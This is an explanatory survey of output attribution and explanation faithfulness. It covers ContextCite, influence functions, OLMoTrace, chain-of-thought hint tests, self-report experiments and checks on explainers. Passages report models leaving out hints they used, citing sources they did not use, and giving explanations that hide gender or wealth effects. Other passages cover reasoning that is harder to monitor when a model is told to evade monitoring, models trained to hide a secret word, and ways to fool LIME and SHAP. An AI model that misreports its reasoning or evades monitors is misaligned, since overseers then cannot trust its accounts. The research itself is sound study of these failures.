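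The ProxySPEX tests used DistilBERT, two eight-billion-parameter Llama models, and CLIP, which compares pictures with text. ProxySPEX scored about 15% to 25% higher than a linear fit at reconstructing outputs. For 100 sentences, the formula used in the experiments gives 1,300 to 5,300 runs, still far more than ContextCite's 32 to 256. The trees may miss interactions that don't contain important subgroups. For the lender's letter, ContextCite seems the sensible place to start, and ProxySPEX's extra runs are worthwhile mainly when an answer combines several documents.

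### What attention can and cannot show

Using attention weights as scores would take much less computation, because the model calculates them anyway. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against this use in *Attention is not Explanation*. In their experiments, the weights were often uncorrelated with importance measured by gradients, and very different weights could lead to the same prediction. If other weights would have given the same prediction, it is hard to call the original ones the reason for it.

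Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must consider the whole model. The alternative weights did poorly on a simple diagnostic test, which suggests that the trained weights contained information the alternatives lacked. They concluded that the earlier work had not disproved the usefulness of attention. They tested recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time.

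Part of the ContextCite group later measured how useful attention is in transformers. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, presented AT2, which gives each attention head its own coefficient:

score of source i = Σ_h θ_h × A_h(i)

Here A_h(i) is the attention from head h to source i as the model writes the statement, and θ_h is how much the method should rely on that head. In one example, a model writes that the shortest field goal by the American football player Neil Rackers was 21 yards. One head attends to the distances of his three field goals, while others attend to apparently unrelated words.

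AT2 learns the coefficients by hiding random tokens from the attention heads and recording how the probability of the statement changes. Training uses 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or 64,000 model runs. ContextCite would need as many runs to explain 2,000 statements at its lowest setting of 32 runs per statement. After training, AT2 explains a new statement in less than half the time of a single model run.

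The researchers tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini with 400 examples from each of four datasets. They also tested it on the written reasoning of a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using two more datasets. AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new linear model for every statement using many removals. It also did well when they trained it on general examples instead of examples from the task at hand. Averaging all heads was much less reliable, especially on Phi-3.5-mini.

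If an attention weight is zero, that head used no information from that position. But a large weight can have almost no effect on the output, as with the head that gave "income" a weight of 0.9. A large weight also doesn't show which word the information originally came from, because in later layers the vector at one word already contains information from others. Attention weights are good evidence of what an answer depended on only after someone has checked, for the same model, which heads' weights predict the effect of removing text.

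### Cited sources and sources that mattered

Many chatbots cite documents that a search has added to their prompt, a set-up called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, but it is faithful only if the statement depended on the document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that uses information learned in training to answer that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document that supports the answer. Researchers call this post-rationalisation.

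A passage can also cause a statement without supporting it, as when the lender's model misreads "50 points" on the policy page as "50 days". A search for supporting documents would find nothing, whereas ContextCite should lead the analyst to the sentence that the model misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B was better at judging whether its own answers were correct when it saw only the sentences ContextCite had selected than when it saw the whole context.

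Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured how often language models cite sources they did not use. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful in this way. They compared an ordinary chat model with three search agents that developers had trained from it by rewarding correct answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful, and one agent's were slightly less so. This is plausible because a correct answer earned the same reward whether or not the agent had used the source it cited.

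Removal tests are also harder to interpret when the model has already learned the material in a passage. The passage may support the answer but score close to zero because the model can answer without it. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) trained models on some documents, then gave them prompts that combined passages from those documents with passages on unfamiliar material. They tested ContextCite and three other methods on models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. For Llama 3 8B, the rankings of passages before and after training overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

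Trinh and colleagues call such scores unfaithful because they want a method to credit a passage for the knowledge it contains. That label seems too harsh if the question is what would happen without the passage, since a score near zero is then correct. But such scores are a serious problem for anyone who deletes evidence because it scored low. The methods also couldn't reliably distinguish answers that came from the prompt from those that came from training.

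Another approach uses a model's internal values to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's memory. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) does this with small classifiers called probes. When either source could supply the answer, the probes attributed 87.1% of answers to the prompt. When the prompt contained only irrelevant text, they attributed 92% to memory, so they weren't simply detecting whether a document was present.

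### Influence functions

The letter mentioned at the start, "Your income is too low for the loan you asked for", refers to a loan size. If the prompt doesn't mention a loan size, that part of the letter probably comes from training. Researchers could test directly whether a training document mattered by removing it, retraining the model and comparing the results, but nobody can do this for each of millions of documents.

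Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. If training uses N examples, the effect of removing example z is

change in f ≈ (1/N) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and f is the output to explain, such as the log probability of a statement. L(z, θ) is the model's error on the training example z. The symbol ∇ stands for a list of slopes, one for each parameter, so ∇L shows how the error on z changes as each parameter changes, and ∇f shows the same for the output. H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average training error, which measure how sharply that error rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

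Suppose a model's only parameter is its prediction of how many days late a payment will be, and it is trained on four payments that were 10, 10, 10 and 30 days late. Minimising half the squared error gives the average, 15. For the last payment, ∇L is 15 − 30 = −15, while ∇f and H are both 1. For removing this payment, the formula gives a change in the prediction of −15 / 4 = −3.75 days. Retraining without it gives a prediction of 10, a change of −5. The estimate is too small because the formula is accurate only for tiny changes to the training data, and this payment is a quarter of the data. With 1,000 payments, the error would be 0.1%.

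For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would contain about 2.7 sextillion numbers, which makes it impractical to use directly. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated influences in models of up to that size using an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of H from two much smaller tables. For a layer with 768 × 3,072 parameters, this replaces 5.6 trillion numbers with about 10 million, but it ignores how layers depend on each other.

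In larger models, the influential training texts resembled the prompt less in wording and more in meaning. But influence fell almost to zero when a text's key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the prompt.

Every training example also has a list of slopes, one for each model parameter. *TRAK* (2023) compresses these lists with random projections, which combine many numbers into a few while roughly preserving how similar the lists are. It treats the trained model as linear near its final parameters and averages the results over several trained models.

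### Do the predictions match retraining?

To check such estimates, researchers train many models on random parts of the data, which is ContextCite's design with training examples in place of sentences. The datamodels method fits a linear regression to the results and uses its parameters to measure each example's influence (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Researchers can then test how well other methods predict the same results without retraining.

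A common test of influence estimates uses GPT-2 and a collection of Wikipedia articles. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) adds up the estimated influences for 100 subsets, each containing half the data, and compares the ranking of these totals with the errors of models retrained on the subsets. A second test removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again, starting from the already trained GPT-2. This shows what the extra training contributed, but not where the model learned everything else.

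Influence functions have had mostly discouraging results on language models. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that they performed poorly in most settings. The paper attributed this to errors in approximating H⁻¹ and uncertainty over whether training had converged. The most basic problem it identified was that a change in parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) described influence estimates as often only weakly related to the effects of filtering or reweighting the training data. It also discusses an attempt to alter behaviour by editing influential examples, which worked reliably only for image models. In language models, the effect faded with longer training.

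The methods also disagree with each other. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared scores based on gradients, internal values and similar wording, and found that agreement between these types was low and depended on the task. They suggest that the methods can still be about equally useful in practice because they agree on the relative importance of documents, even though they rank the full training data differently.

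Redundancy probably explains part of the difficulty. If a thousand documents state a fact, removing one should change almost nothing, just as with the lender's two pages. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the training pictures of an image classifier and found this kind of overlap between similar pictures, as well as pictures that helped only in combination, neither of which a single score for each example can express.

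BM25, a standard text search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that this simple method beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. For now, a high influence score for a large language model is a reason to investigate a document. Claiming that the document caused an answer would require retraining the model without it.

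### Finding the same words with OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, searches trillions of training tokens for text that also appears in a model's answer. It doesn't estimate influence, and a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer.

The software looks for the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, then uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them. To find these stretches, it uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow. Because the list is sorted, each step of a search rules out half of the remaining positions, so searching a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps.

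Exact matching makes the results easy to check, but a small change in wording can hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower than a competing method at ranking the true source near the top. The new names had broken the text into short pieces that also appeared in many other programs.

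A match with training text also doesn't explain why a model made a decision. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace on moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B, an open model from the same institute. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. The decision is probably much shorter than the reasoning, so its share would be small even if the model copied all parts equally.

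If the lender used an open model, OLMoTrace might find "Your income is too low" in hundreds of old refusal letters. That would show that the phrase is common in the training data, but not that the model learned it from any particular letter. With a closed commercial model, the lender couldn't run the search because it wouldn't have the training data.

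## Can a model give a true account of its own processing?

The lender could also ask its language model why it wrote "Your income is too low". The model would answer with a self-explanation, an account of its own output or processing. It generates this account one token at a time, like any other text, so the account may be true or may only be the sort of reason people usually give. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described using the addition method taught in school, but its attribution graph showed a different method.

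Self-explanations come in three kinds, and each needs its own test of faithfulness:

| Self-explanation | In the lender's case | It is faithful if |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before an answer | The model writes out its steps and then the letter | The letter depends on those steps, and they include whatever decided it |
| An explanation requested afterwards | An employee asks why the letter mentions income | Changing the factors it names would have changed the letter, and changing the others would not |
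| A report on an internal state | An employee asks how heavily the model weighs income | It matches a measurement of that state and changes when researchers change the state |

When the employee asks afterwards, the model's attention heads can still use values from the positions where it read the file and wrote the letter. But the model can also make up a plausible reason from the text alone, as any outsider could, so experiments on self-explanation have to rule out guessing.

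### Planted hints

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that such text can hide what decided an answer. In one task, they gave models ambiguous questions that invite a stereotype, along with weak evidence about each person, such as what they were doing. Some models made a biased choice and cited that evidence as their reason. The explanations could also hide a tendency to agree with the user's suggestions.

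Later studies measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. If the model switches to C when the hint is there, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this test to reasoning models and found that they often left out hints they had used.

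Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured how often reasoning models and ordinary models acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. R1 still left the hint out in about two cases in five.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Averaging over equal numbers of each would give about 48%, which is far from either rate. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models' reasoning also concealed systematic biases on naturally worded questions with no planted hint, though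 less often in reasoning models.

Developers also read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* of September 2026 reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding was based largely on tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring.

Hint tests reveal omissions, but they don't show whether the written steps affected the answer. To test that, researchers have cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased them. Suppose the lender's model writes "40 + 30 − 10 − 12 = 48, so refuse". A researcher changes the 12 to 2 and the total to 58, then lets the model continue from there. If it still refuses, its decision didn't depend on the written sum.

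### Do the stated reasons match the real ones?

A hint test covers only the factor that researchers planted. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compared all the main concepts in a question with those in the model's explanation. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

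To measure this in general, a second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them changed or removed. The researchers then calculate three numbers:

effect = average of D(answers to the changed question ‖ answers to the original)

mention = share of explanations that imply the concept mattered

faithfulness = correlation between effect and mention across the concepts

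D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. One asks for help with measurements while the other checks the oven, and the model has to say who is generally incompetent. GPT-4o gave these results:

| Concept | Effect | Mention |
|---|---|---|
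| What each man was doing | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% |
| How wealthy each man was | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the actions were ambiguous. But when the question left out the men's wealth, it often chose the man asking for help. The mention of wealth had evidently made it more cautious, perhaps because of safety training, but its explanations didn't mention this effect. The plain correlation in the table is −0.50. Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that borrows information from similar questions, which gives −0.34. The 90% interval runs from −0.92 to 0.28, so the score for a single question is very uncertain.

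Over 30 questions of this type, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored highest on both sets, but the intervals overlap too much to rank the models. In one medical case, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it and always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect.

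### Asking a model how it weighs attributes

Naming a factor is easier than stating how much it counts. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini can do the harder task. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between flats. The options differed in five attributes, such as size and ceiling height, and for each attribute the researchers drew a random weighting between −100 and 100. The decision-maker takes the option with the higher

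score = ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅

where o is the value of an attribute, converted to a common scale, and ω is its weighting. Suppose Macbeth's weightings are 80 for ceiling height and −40 for size, and the other three attributes are equal. A flat with values of 0.9 and 0.5 gets 72 − 20 = 52 points from these two attributes. One with values of 0.4 and 0.1 gets 32 − 4 = 28, so he takes the first flat. The weightings do the same job as the 10 and −5 in the loan formula. They aren't parameters of GPT-4o itself.

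The experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune the models, which means training finished models further, on 5,000 choices, 50 for each decision-maker. The examples contained the options and the choice but never the weightings.
2. Have the models make 50 new choices for each decision-maker, and use logistic regression to estimate which weightings would produce those choices.
3. In separate conversations, ask the models to imagine making such a choice and to state only how heavily they weigh each attribute. Repeat this ten times and average the replies.

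The design keeps the models from guessing the weightings by common sense, because Macbeth is as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models also can't infer the weightings from their own past choices, because those choices are in other conversations. As a further control, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had never seen the decision-makers' choices.

| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
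|---|---|---|
| Random weightings and weightings used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weightings used and the original models' reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weightings used and the fine-tuned models' reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The fine-tuned models' reports therefore contained information about their weightings that couldn't have come from common sense. But a correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weightings used, so a single reported number may be far off. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that reported every weighting at half its true size would still score 1.

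For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weightings of 50 decision-makers and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the two halves. After this, the models' reports accounted for more than half of the variation. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best result reported for people describing their own weightings is similar, at about 0.80.

They also tested 100 new decision-makers whose preferences the models had to imagine. Training on accurate reports raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The benefit therefore extends beyond preferences instilled by fine-tuning, but this result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the models presumably based these choices on ordinary ideas of what people like and could have based their reports on the same ideas. The training may partly have taught them to express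 such ideas as numbers.

The paper's title refers to "complex internal processes", which goes further than the measurements do. The researchers estimated the weightings from the models' choices, and a regression produces five numbers even if the network compares the options in a quite different way. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspect at all. Fine-tuning on the choices may, as a side effect, have made the models state matching weightings without introspecting when asked.

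The decisions were also simpler than the lender's, because the attributes in the rule did not interact, so one number for each was enough. The models' reports covered only their general weightings, not how much an attribute counted in a particular decision, which is what the refused applicant wants to know.

### Training a model to predict experiments on itself

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models on the results of interventions instead of choices. In one task, the model had to predict whether and how an answer would change after activation patching. In another, the question came with a line such as "Hint: A", and the model had to predict what the answer would be without it. The table shows how often the predictions about Qwen3-8B were completely right:

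| Model that makes the prediction | Patching | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen3-8B predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that about half the answers would change. Asking an ordinary model whether a hint mattered is therefore a poor test, even if the model can learn to answer well. Qwen predicts its own behaviour better than Llama predicts it. This is evidence of what the researchers call privileged access, a model's ability to use its own internals to explain itself.

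A third task suggests that the advantage comes from similarity to the model being explained, and that a closely related model can do as well as the model itself. The models had to describe which texts activate an internal feature of Llama 3.1 8B. That model scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, and the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9, which rose to 74.1 after Li and colleagues trained a translation between its internal vectors and those of Llama 3.1 8B.

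The researchers kept the model under study fixed and trained a copy, so the trained model also describes an earlier version of itself. The copy learns any errors the original method made, such as wrong labels for features. Li and colleagues recommend checking its explanations against more rigorous methods when much is at stake. If the lender wants to know whether one sentence changed a letter, running the model without that sentence is simpler and more reliable than using a trained explainer. Trained explainers make more sense when there are thousands of experiments to run.

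### Translating internal activity into words

Researchers can also bypass the model's own account and train a translator for its internal vectors. One type, called an activation oracle, receives a vector and answers questions about it. A natural language autoencoder works without questions. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes the design, one part, the verbaliser, turns a vector h into a description d in ordinary language. The other, the reconstructor, uses only d to produce a vector ĥ. Training rewards the verbaliser for a small error:

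reward = −(average squared difference between h and ĥ)

This resembles a sparse autoencoder with an English text in place of the list of features, so nobody has to label the features afterwards.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions of a model's internal vectors contain anything the model wouldn't state when asked. Qwen3-8B had to name a blogger's age group, a book's period or the native language of an essay's author, given either the text itself or descriptions of four to eight of its own internal vectors from that text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

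In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that developers had trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's internal vectors from the trained model's and translated the difference into text. This revealed the secret word for most of the models.

A fluent description may not come from the model under study. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites findings that existing tests can be solved from the conversation alone, and that translators often report their own knowledge rather than the model's. A secret word the model learned in training is a better test because it isn't in the prompt.

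Training also rewards a description only for identifying a vector. "A refusal letter, just before the word that describes the applicant's income" might be enough to reconstruct the vector in the lender's model, but it doesn't explain why the next word is "low". *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this objection. It also notes that training starts from Claude's summaries of the preceding text, which probably favors descriptions of what the model has read over descriptions of what it is doing.

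### Which internal states can a model report?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues searched Anthropic's models for the internal representations that the models' reports come from. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that people can report and reason with only the small part of their brain activity that reaches a shared "workspace". The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

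The researchers measured how a small change in the residual stream at layer ℓ affects the final vector at the same and later positions, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂x_final / ∂x_ℓ

Leaving out normalisation, each token w then gets a score much like a logit:

z_w = u_w · (J_ℓ x_ℓ)

J_ℓ converts a vector from a middle layer into the form it would typically have at the end of the model. The tokens with the highest scores are words the vector tends to make the model write, now or later. Each token therefore has its own direction in the residual stream at that layer.

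In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" scored highly just before the answer, and when they replaced its direction with the one for "Rugby", the model named rugby. They then divided the model's representation of a concept into the part made up of word directions and the rest. The word directions accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. When the researchers swapped that part, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. The model's reports therefore draw mostly on a small part of what it represents.

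The next experiments bear most directly on faithfulness. While the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages.

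Something similar happened with line length. A model that continues a text with lines of equal length has to track that length. When asked for the length in one case, the model answered 46. After the researchers replaced the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, it answered 65 but still broke its lines in the same place.

A model can thus use one representation of a fact to act and another to report it. The two normally agree, so the report is accurate, but it doesn't describe what produced the behaviour. This may also be true of the weightings in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment. A model could choose flats using one mechanism and state its weightings using another, and the correlations would look the same as if it used one mechanism for both.

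A model's report of its own processing is more likely to be true when the task needs an unspoken intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must first identify the spider. Swapping the model's internal representation of "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, and such swaps worked in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5. The representation that the model can put into words therefore also helped produce the answer.

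In the same study, suppressing the most active word directions hurt the model's results on maths problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the model uses the written steps to reach its answer, in place of something it would otherwise have to keep in its internal workspace.

Their method covers only concepts with a single-token name, and some of its readings make no sense to people. It also lists words without showing how they relate. For the lender's letter, it might show "income", "debts" and "low" without showing whether the income or the debts were low. The researchers can't yet predict which tasks rely on reportable representations, so nobody could tell the lender in advance whether its model can report why it wrote about income.

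## How can an explanation be checked against the model?

Anyone can check an explanation of the loan model by doing the arithmetic. For a large neural network, nobody has a correct explanation to compare against, so researchers test explanations indirectly. Most tests are of four kinds, and each relies on an assumption that may be false.

| Test | The explanation passes if | The test assumes that |
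|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removing the factors it calls important changes the output more than removing others | The model behaves normally on what is left |
| Randomisation | It changes when researchers scramble what the model has learned | Different models should have different explanations |
| Planted cause | It identifies a cause that researchers built in | The model really uses that cause |
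| New intervention | It predicts the result of a change that nobody used to build it | A wrong explanation would have predicted something else |

### Deleting the important factors

Suppose a neural network has learned to give every past applicant the same score as the loan formula. None of them earned less than 1,000 euros a month, so training didn't determine what the network does below that. It might give 90 points to anyone with no income. If an analyst deletes the refused applicant's income by setting it to zero, her score rises from 48 to 90, and her income seems to have lowered her score by 42 points. With the formula, the same deletion lowers her score to 30. The test gives opposite results for two models that agree on every past applicant, because it uses an income that none of those applicants had.

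Sarpong and Commey list such unrealistic inputs among the common causes of failure in attribution. The test may also share the flaw of the method it is meant to check. An attribution method that sets income to zero would assign −42 points to her income, and a deletion test that also sets it to zero would confirm the figure.

Hooker and co-authors proposed a way round this, called remove and retrain. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes it as retraining the model with and without the features identified as most important in an explanation. The model retrained without those features is then tested on the same kind of data it was trained on, but it is a different model from the one being explained. If the lender's data also contains the late fee from the earlier example, a model retrained without the missed payment can use the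 fee instead and predict just as well. The missed payment then looks unimportant, although it took 12 points off the refused applicant's score in the original model. Krishna and colleagues also point out that outside auditors usually can't retrain the model.

### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods that highlight the pixels an image classifier supposedly relied on. They replaced the classifier's trained parameters with random ones, layer by layer from last to first, and recalculated the highlighted picture at each step. If the picture stays the same after all the parameters have been replaced, it can't show what the model learned.

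Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their pictures hardly changed even when the whole network was random. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. An edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model, produced pictures strikingly similar to those of some attribution methods. A highlighted outline of a bird may therefore look convincing only because the photograph contains a bird.

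A second version of the test uses a network trained on pictures with shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of the labels. This network can't have learned any real connection between pictures and labels, so its explanations should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The bird was still visible after several groups of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the contributions no longer matched the original ones. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies each slope by the difference between the pixel and its reference value. For a white digit on a black background with an all-black reference, every background pixel gets zero whatever the model does, so the digit's shape remains visible.

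An explanation can pass this test without being informative. A program that turned the parameters into a meaningless pattern would pass, since new parameters would give a new pattern. Failing may also be less conclusive than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and the result looked clearly different from that of a random network. The original verdict thus depended partly on the pictures, since a good explanation and a bad one may look alike when there is only one thing to highlight.

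### Planting a cause

The researchers also planted a cause in those pictures with several objects by choosing which object would determine the label. Hidden instructions in a document and hints in a question are planted causes too. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) uses simulated data to check whether attribution methods assign relevance correctly.

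Planting a cause gives researchers a known answer to compare explanations with, but they still have to check that the model uses that cause. If the simulated outcome depends on missed payments but the network has learned to use late fees instead, a method that correctly names late fees will fail the test. Planted causes also tend to be stronger than natural ones. ContextCite nearly always found hidden instructions, but this is weak evidence that it would find a sentence that only slightly changed the wording of a letter.

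### Predicting a new intervention

The most demanding test is to use the explanation to predict something that could turn out to be false. Gao and colleagues did this when they worked out from a circuit that their model would close long lists incorrectly. Contributions often can't be tested this way, because a factor's contribution doesn't necessarily determine what happens when that factor changes, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

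One way to test an explanation of a model's internal steps is to copy values from one run into another. Suppose someone claims that a model adds 36 and 59 by carrying a 1, and that a certain part of its internal vector holds the carry. If the claim is right, copying that part from a run on 31 + 52, which needs no carry, into the run on 36 + 59 should make the model answer 85 instead of 95. Any other answer means that the model doesn't carry or that the carry is held elsewhere.

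### When attribution methods disagree

Since no single test shows which method is right, many analysts use several. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Only one thought the raw numbers from different methods were comparable. The others worried when methods differed on which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

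The simplest of their measures is the share of top features that two explanations A and B have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

When the refused applicant is compared with a reference applicant who earns 2,000 euros, the two largest contributions are the missed payment and income. When the reference applicant earns 4,000 euros, they are the missed payment and debts. The two explanations share only one of their top two factors, so their agreement at k = 2 is 1/2, although both are correct. Sarpong and Commey therefore think that "Which method is right?" is usually a badly posed question.

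Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets. Sarpong and Commey report a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction, where 1 means the same order. In an online study, 24 data scientists had to choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of the answers, they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no way of deciding.

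*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanation methods to interactions and to features that depend on each other, and looks for regions of the data where the methods agree. In the loan model, all applicants with a clean record form one such region if the reference applicant also has a clean record. The interaction term is then zero, and Shapley values, integrated gradients and changing one factor at a time all give income 10 points per thousand euros. The type of model also affects the explanation. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, reports from 24 datasets that features can receive very different contributions in models with identical predictions. The contributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, but not between tree models and linear ones.

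*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) treats strong disagreement between explanation methods as a warning, but notes that methods in close agreement can all be wrong. For example, all methods that set income to zero would agree about the network that gives applicants with zero income 90 points.

### Explanations that hide a bias

A dishonest owner can exploit the same weakness. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to make both methods produce innocent-looking explanations of a biased model. Broadly, LIME and SHAP run the model on many artificial cases, which often don't resemble real people. The explanation can therefore reflect how the model treats artificial cases and miss a bias that affects only real ones. An auditor who saw only these explanations might clear a lender that discriminates.

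*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) proposes to detect this with software that recognises unusual inputs and checks whether the model treats them differently. SHAP was easier to defend than LIME because its artificial cases are more realistic. The defence needs realistic examples, which can be expensive or difficult to obtain. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence against the same attack. An auditor can also compare the lender's actual decisions on pairs of applicants who differ in little except the suspected factor. This requires many records, but the owner can't pass the test by treating artificial cases differently.

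### A shared benchmark for internal explanations

Researchers looking for circuits once tested each new method in their own way, so the results were hard to compare. *MIB* (2025) presents the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which sets common tasks, models and measures. Four of the five tasks are the sentences about Mary and John, addition and subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The fifth, on facts about cities, appears in only one part of the benchmark. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. A private set of test questions makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

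The first part of the benchmark concerns finding circuits. The software replaces everything outside the proposed circuit with values from a prompt that has a different answer, then calculates

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the other prompt's answer. N is the whole model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. If m is 4 for the whole model, −4 with everything replaced and 2 for the circuit, f is 6/8, or 0.75. If m is 6 for the circuit, f is 1.25, because the circuit leaves out parts of the model that lower m.

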